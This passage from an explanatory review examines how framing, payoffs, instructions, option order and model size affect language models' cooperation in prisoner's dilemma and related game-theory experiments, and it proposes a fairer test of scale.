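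The largest changes came at the smallest payoffs, where the penalties are fractions such as 0.06. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle such numbers differently because the numbers are rare, but their experiment can't separate this from other explanations. Most experiments use whole numbers, so their results are unlikely to be off by close to Grok's 64 points.

Playing against a copy may also have magnified the shifts, since two copies that start out less cooperative can reduce each other's cooperation further. But all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

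Within each model, the effect was about twice as large in the most sensitive prompt language as in the least sensitive one. English was the most sensitive for four of the five models. The Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but then asked the model to maximise its reward, so the languages also differed in how clear the instructions were.

The experiment tested only one model per developer, so it can't show whether larger models are steadier. But a change that left the incentives the same shifted GPT-5.4 Nano's result by 24 points, about as much as the gap between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano in Affonso's study.

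### Cover stories and visible payoffs

In an early experiment, Lorè and Heydari (2023, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*) compared how much the payoffs and the story around them influenced models' choices. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four one-shot games under five cover stories: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives, an environmental conference, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. They ran each combination of game and story 300 times per model.

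One game was the prisoner's dilemma, and the other three rank the payoffs differently. In the "prisoner's delight", cooperating always earns more. In the stag hunt, a player does best by matching its partner's move, and in snowdrift (also called chicken) it does best by making the opposite move.

GPT-4's choices depended mainly on the game. Under most of the stories, it cooperated in the prisoner's delight and the stag hunt and defected in the other two games. But when the partner was a friend, it cooperated every time in all four games, so changing only the story raised its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from close to zero to 100%. Its explanations in these cases stressed the long-term relationship, although the rules described no later rounds. In Akata and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 refused to forgive under both of the cover stories they tried, but a different story might still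 change that result.

GPT-3.5 usually defected, even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting could only lower its score. Lorè and Heydari conclude that stories influenced it more than payoffs did. Neither had much effect, however. Their measure of how much each game or story helps predict a model's choices, summed across all games and stories, is 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.88 for GPT-4.

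GPT-4's choices therefore depended more on the payoffs, relative to the story, than the other two models' choices did. But GPT-4 sorted the four games into only two groups, while Llama 2 made finer distinctions between them. GPT-4 also often described games other than the prisoner's dilemma as versions of it. OpenAI's models could use up to 50 tokens to answer and Llama 2 only eight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

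*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how formal language affects 15 newer models. Its 1,535 one-shot scenarios are based on risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. When given only the story, the models cooperated in 47% of the prisoner's dilemma scenarios.

The researchers then added numerical payoffs to the stories. On average, the models chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, they made the equilibrium choice 7.7 percentage points more often. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

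The stories put other people at risk, but the payoffs don't include those people. Removing the story therefore removes a reason to cooperate for any player that cares about bystanders, as well as removing the informal language. Adding numbers to a complete story is a cleaner test of formal language, and it had a smaller effect than removing the story.

That effect also varied by model. The GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B chose the best joint outcome 15 to 30 percentage points less often when payoffs were shown. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it more often. This variation affects comparisons between models of different sizes, as the story-only results for the prisoner's dilemma show.

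| Family | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or more expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 3B: 77% | 70B: 84% |
| Qwen3 | 8B: 27% | 30B: 13% |
| GPT-5 | Nano: 49% | Mini: 66% |
| Claude 4.5 | Sonnet: 75% | Opus: 98% |
| Gemini 3 | Flash: 18% | Pro: 9% |

The larger model cooperated more in three families and less in two, and Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and the joint outcome. Showing the payoffs probably widens the gap between the two Llamas, since only the smaller one's behavior changed much. Across all six types of game in the benchmark, Qwen3 8B chose the best joint outcome 15 points more often than Qwen3 30B, but its rate fell by at least that much when the prompt showed the payoffs. Which of the two chooses the best joint outcome more often may therefore depend on whether the payoffs are shown.

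The order of the options also affected some models more than others. In a coordination game, where two players succeed by picking the same option, shuffling the order lowered success by 10.5 points on average, but by only three to six points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If weaker models depend more on option order, a fixed order can create an apparent effect of model size.

### Instructions to be fair or selfish

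Instructions can change cooperation even more than stories do. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had copies of GPT-4 play five-round dilemmas with payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0 dollars. Guo prompted every player to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs and thinks strategically, and added either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" to the list of traits.

Two fair players cooperated in 99.4% of their moves, two selfish ones in 9.1%, and a mixed pair in 18.9%. Changing a word or two therefore shifted GPT-4's cooperation rate by 90 percentage points, more than the whole range across Affonso's 25 models. The next table shows how often each kind of player cooperated after each possible result of the previous round.

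| Previous round | Selfish player | Fair player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 62.9% | 99.4% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 10.4% | 75.0% |
| Only the partner defected | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Both defected | 8.9% | 5.7% |

The fair player differed from the selfish one in how it treated a partner that had just cooperated, including one it had just exploited, but it was no more forgiving. In mixed pairs, the fair player nearly always cooperated in round one, but the selfish player usually defected, and cooperation rarely recovered.

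Guo also had GPT-4 classify the players' written reasons. More than 95% of the explanations for cooperating in the first four rounds mentioned building a reputation, and fewer than 20% showed any concern for the partner's payoff. In the last round, when a reputation is no longer useful, some players cooperated because they thought defecting would provoke the other player to defect in the same round. This is an error, because the players move simultaneously. Some last-round cooperation that looks like fairness may therefore come from misunderstanding the game.

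Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave fuller roles to three versions of GPT-3.5. The roles fell into five groups, each with three descriptions, and included a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". Each player faced four scripted partners for six rounds: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two versions of tit-for-tat, one of which opened with a defection. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 0 dollars, and Phelps and Russell told every player that the aim was to earn money for itself.

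| Group | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

The roles shifted cooperation in the expected direction, but the standard deviation of cooperation rates within each group was 37 to 39 points, larger than the gap between the most and least cooperative groups. Part of this variation came from the different partners. Phelps and Russell also varied the labels, the order of the options, the use of capitals and whether the model had to explain itself.

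Missing games, in which the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer, complicate the averages. The design called for 6,480 dilemma games per group, but the published counts imply that about 15% are missing from the control group and only 4% from the cooperative group.

The three versions of GPT-3.5 also played differently. In the newest, from November 2023, players told to be altruistic cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever their partner did. In the two earlier versions, they cooperated less with uncooperative partners. So an update can change how a model carries out an instruction, even if its name stays the same.

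The spread between roles was smaller in Phelps and Russell's experiment than in Guo's, but this isn't good evidence that GPT-4 follows instructions more closely than GPT-3.5, because the two experiments used different partners. Guo's players faced each other, so two fair players could keep rewarding each other, whereas half of Phelps and Russell's partners ignored what the model did.

Instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. Han and colleagues began each prompt with either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The table shows the cooperation rate under the first instruction minus the rate under the second, in percentage points.

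| Model | No payoff above 1 | Larger payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, whatever the payoffs. The interrogation story may be the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who talks to the police, which in this game would mean defecting. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini showed this effect only at tiny payoffs, and Han and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about the cause.

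Giving every model the same instruction can still make a comparison of sizes unfair. If larger models follow instructions better, they will look more selfish than smaller ones when all are told to maximise their own points, and kinder when all are told to be fair.

### Cooperation rates outside the human range

In August 2026, Bin Tareaf compared twelve open models with people, whose average cooperation rate he put at 20 to 50% across experiments. The models played ten rounds against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ten of them cooperated at least 73% of the time, and the other two at most 7%.

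Averages over players like these can be misleading. Qwen3 4B never cooperated and Qwen3 8B always did, so together they average 50%, which is within the human range even though neither model's rate is. Adding another model that always cooperates would raise the average to 67%. An average for "language models" therefore depends heavily on which models the researcher included.

The same problem can arise within one model. A cooperation rate of 50% could come from a model that chooses at random, one that alternates, or one that cooperates throughout half of its games and defects throughout the rest. These models would behave very differently towards a partner. Matching each game to a textbook strategy helps only a little. In about 95% of the games that Han and colleagues' method labelled as tit-for-tat, the moves didn't exactly fit any of the four strategies they considered.

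The human range also consists of averages. If a third of people always cooperated and the rest always defected, the human rate would be 33%, but no individual's rate would be within the range. Thirty games by one model are more like thirty games by one person than one game each by thirty people. Bin Tareaf's result is therefore good evidence that a single model can't stand in for a group of people, but weaker evidence that each model plays unlike any person. The range may also be too low for ten-round games, since Embrey and colleagues found that most experienced players open such games by cooperating.

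Bin Tareaf's results include four sizes of Qwen3, all with reasoning mode switched off. The models also played a four-player public goods game. The contributions below are shares of the endowment.

| Model | Cooperation in the dilemma | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
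| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |

The smallest model cooperated least in the dilemma, while the largest contributed least in the public goods game. Both games pit a player's own gain against the group's, yet a researcher who ran only one could report that larger models cooperate more or that they cooperate less, depending on the game.

Some cooperation rates also depended on small details of the prompt. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the options, Qwen3 14B's rate fell 58 points, from 85% to about 27%. That is inside the human range, but for a reason unrelated to playing like a person. Asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation from 100% to about 1%.

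Such large effects of presentation were uncommon. Across three of the benchmark's games, presenting the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes such as a new persona, a moral framing or a request to reason had a significant effect in 56 of 111. Most results would hold if a list were reordered, but finding the exceptions requires testing.

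### A fair test of scale

A fair test of scale would use one model family from one generation, in at least four published sizes with the same training and numerical precision. Two sizes are too few, because cooperation rose and fell between neighbouring sizes of both Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3. Researchers would test each size with and without reasoning, and repeat the experiment with other families.

Models of every size should face the same scripted partners. Teo's Qwen 2.5 experiment comes closest to this design, but each model played with copies of itself, so the partners changed with model size. The scripts should include unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They should also include a partner that defects once by accident and then plays tit-for-tat, because forgiving that partner earns a higher payoff.

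The test should compare games with a known last round to games with an uncertain end, matched in average length. Ten fixed rounds can be paired with a continuation probability of 0.9, and two fixed rounds with 0.5. One-round games described in both ways would show whether the wording alone changes behavior. The games must also end as the prompt describes.

Only some payoff changes should alter a good player's choices. The table gives the expected points against tit-for-tat when the continuation probability is 0.5.

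| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5, 0 | 16 | 15 |
| 100, 80, 50, 0 | 160 | 150 |
| 12, 8, 5, 0 | 16 | 17 |

A player trying to earn the most should cooperate under the first two sets of payoffs and defect under the third, where the threshold for sustaining cooperation rises from 0.4 to 0.57.

Researchers should vary the wording in the same way for every model size, including the labels, the order of the options, the cover story and whether the prompt sets a goal. Testing every combination would take too many games, but they can draw combinations at random, as Phelps and Russell did.

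Researchers should also check that each model understands the rules. They can ask what payoff each pair of moves gives, what the partner did last, whether another round is certain, and which move earns more against a partner that always defects. They should ask these questions in separate conversations so that the questions don't influence how the model plays. They should keep models that fail in the published results, mark the failures, and count unreadable answers as missing rather than as defections.

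To count as an effect of size, a trend in cooperation would have to keep its direction across wordings and exceed the shifts caused by changing the units or reordering the list. Planning would show in how models respond to the payoffs. If larger models switched to defection when the temptation payoff rose from 10 to 12 but kept the same choices after a tenfold change in units, and smaller models did not show this pattern, size would have improved planning even if every model had the same average cooperation rate.
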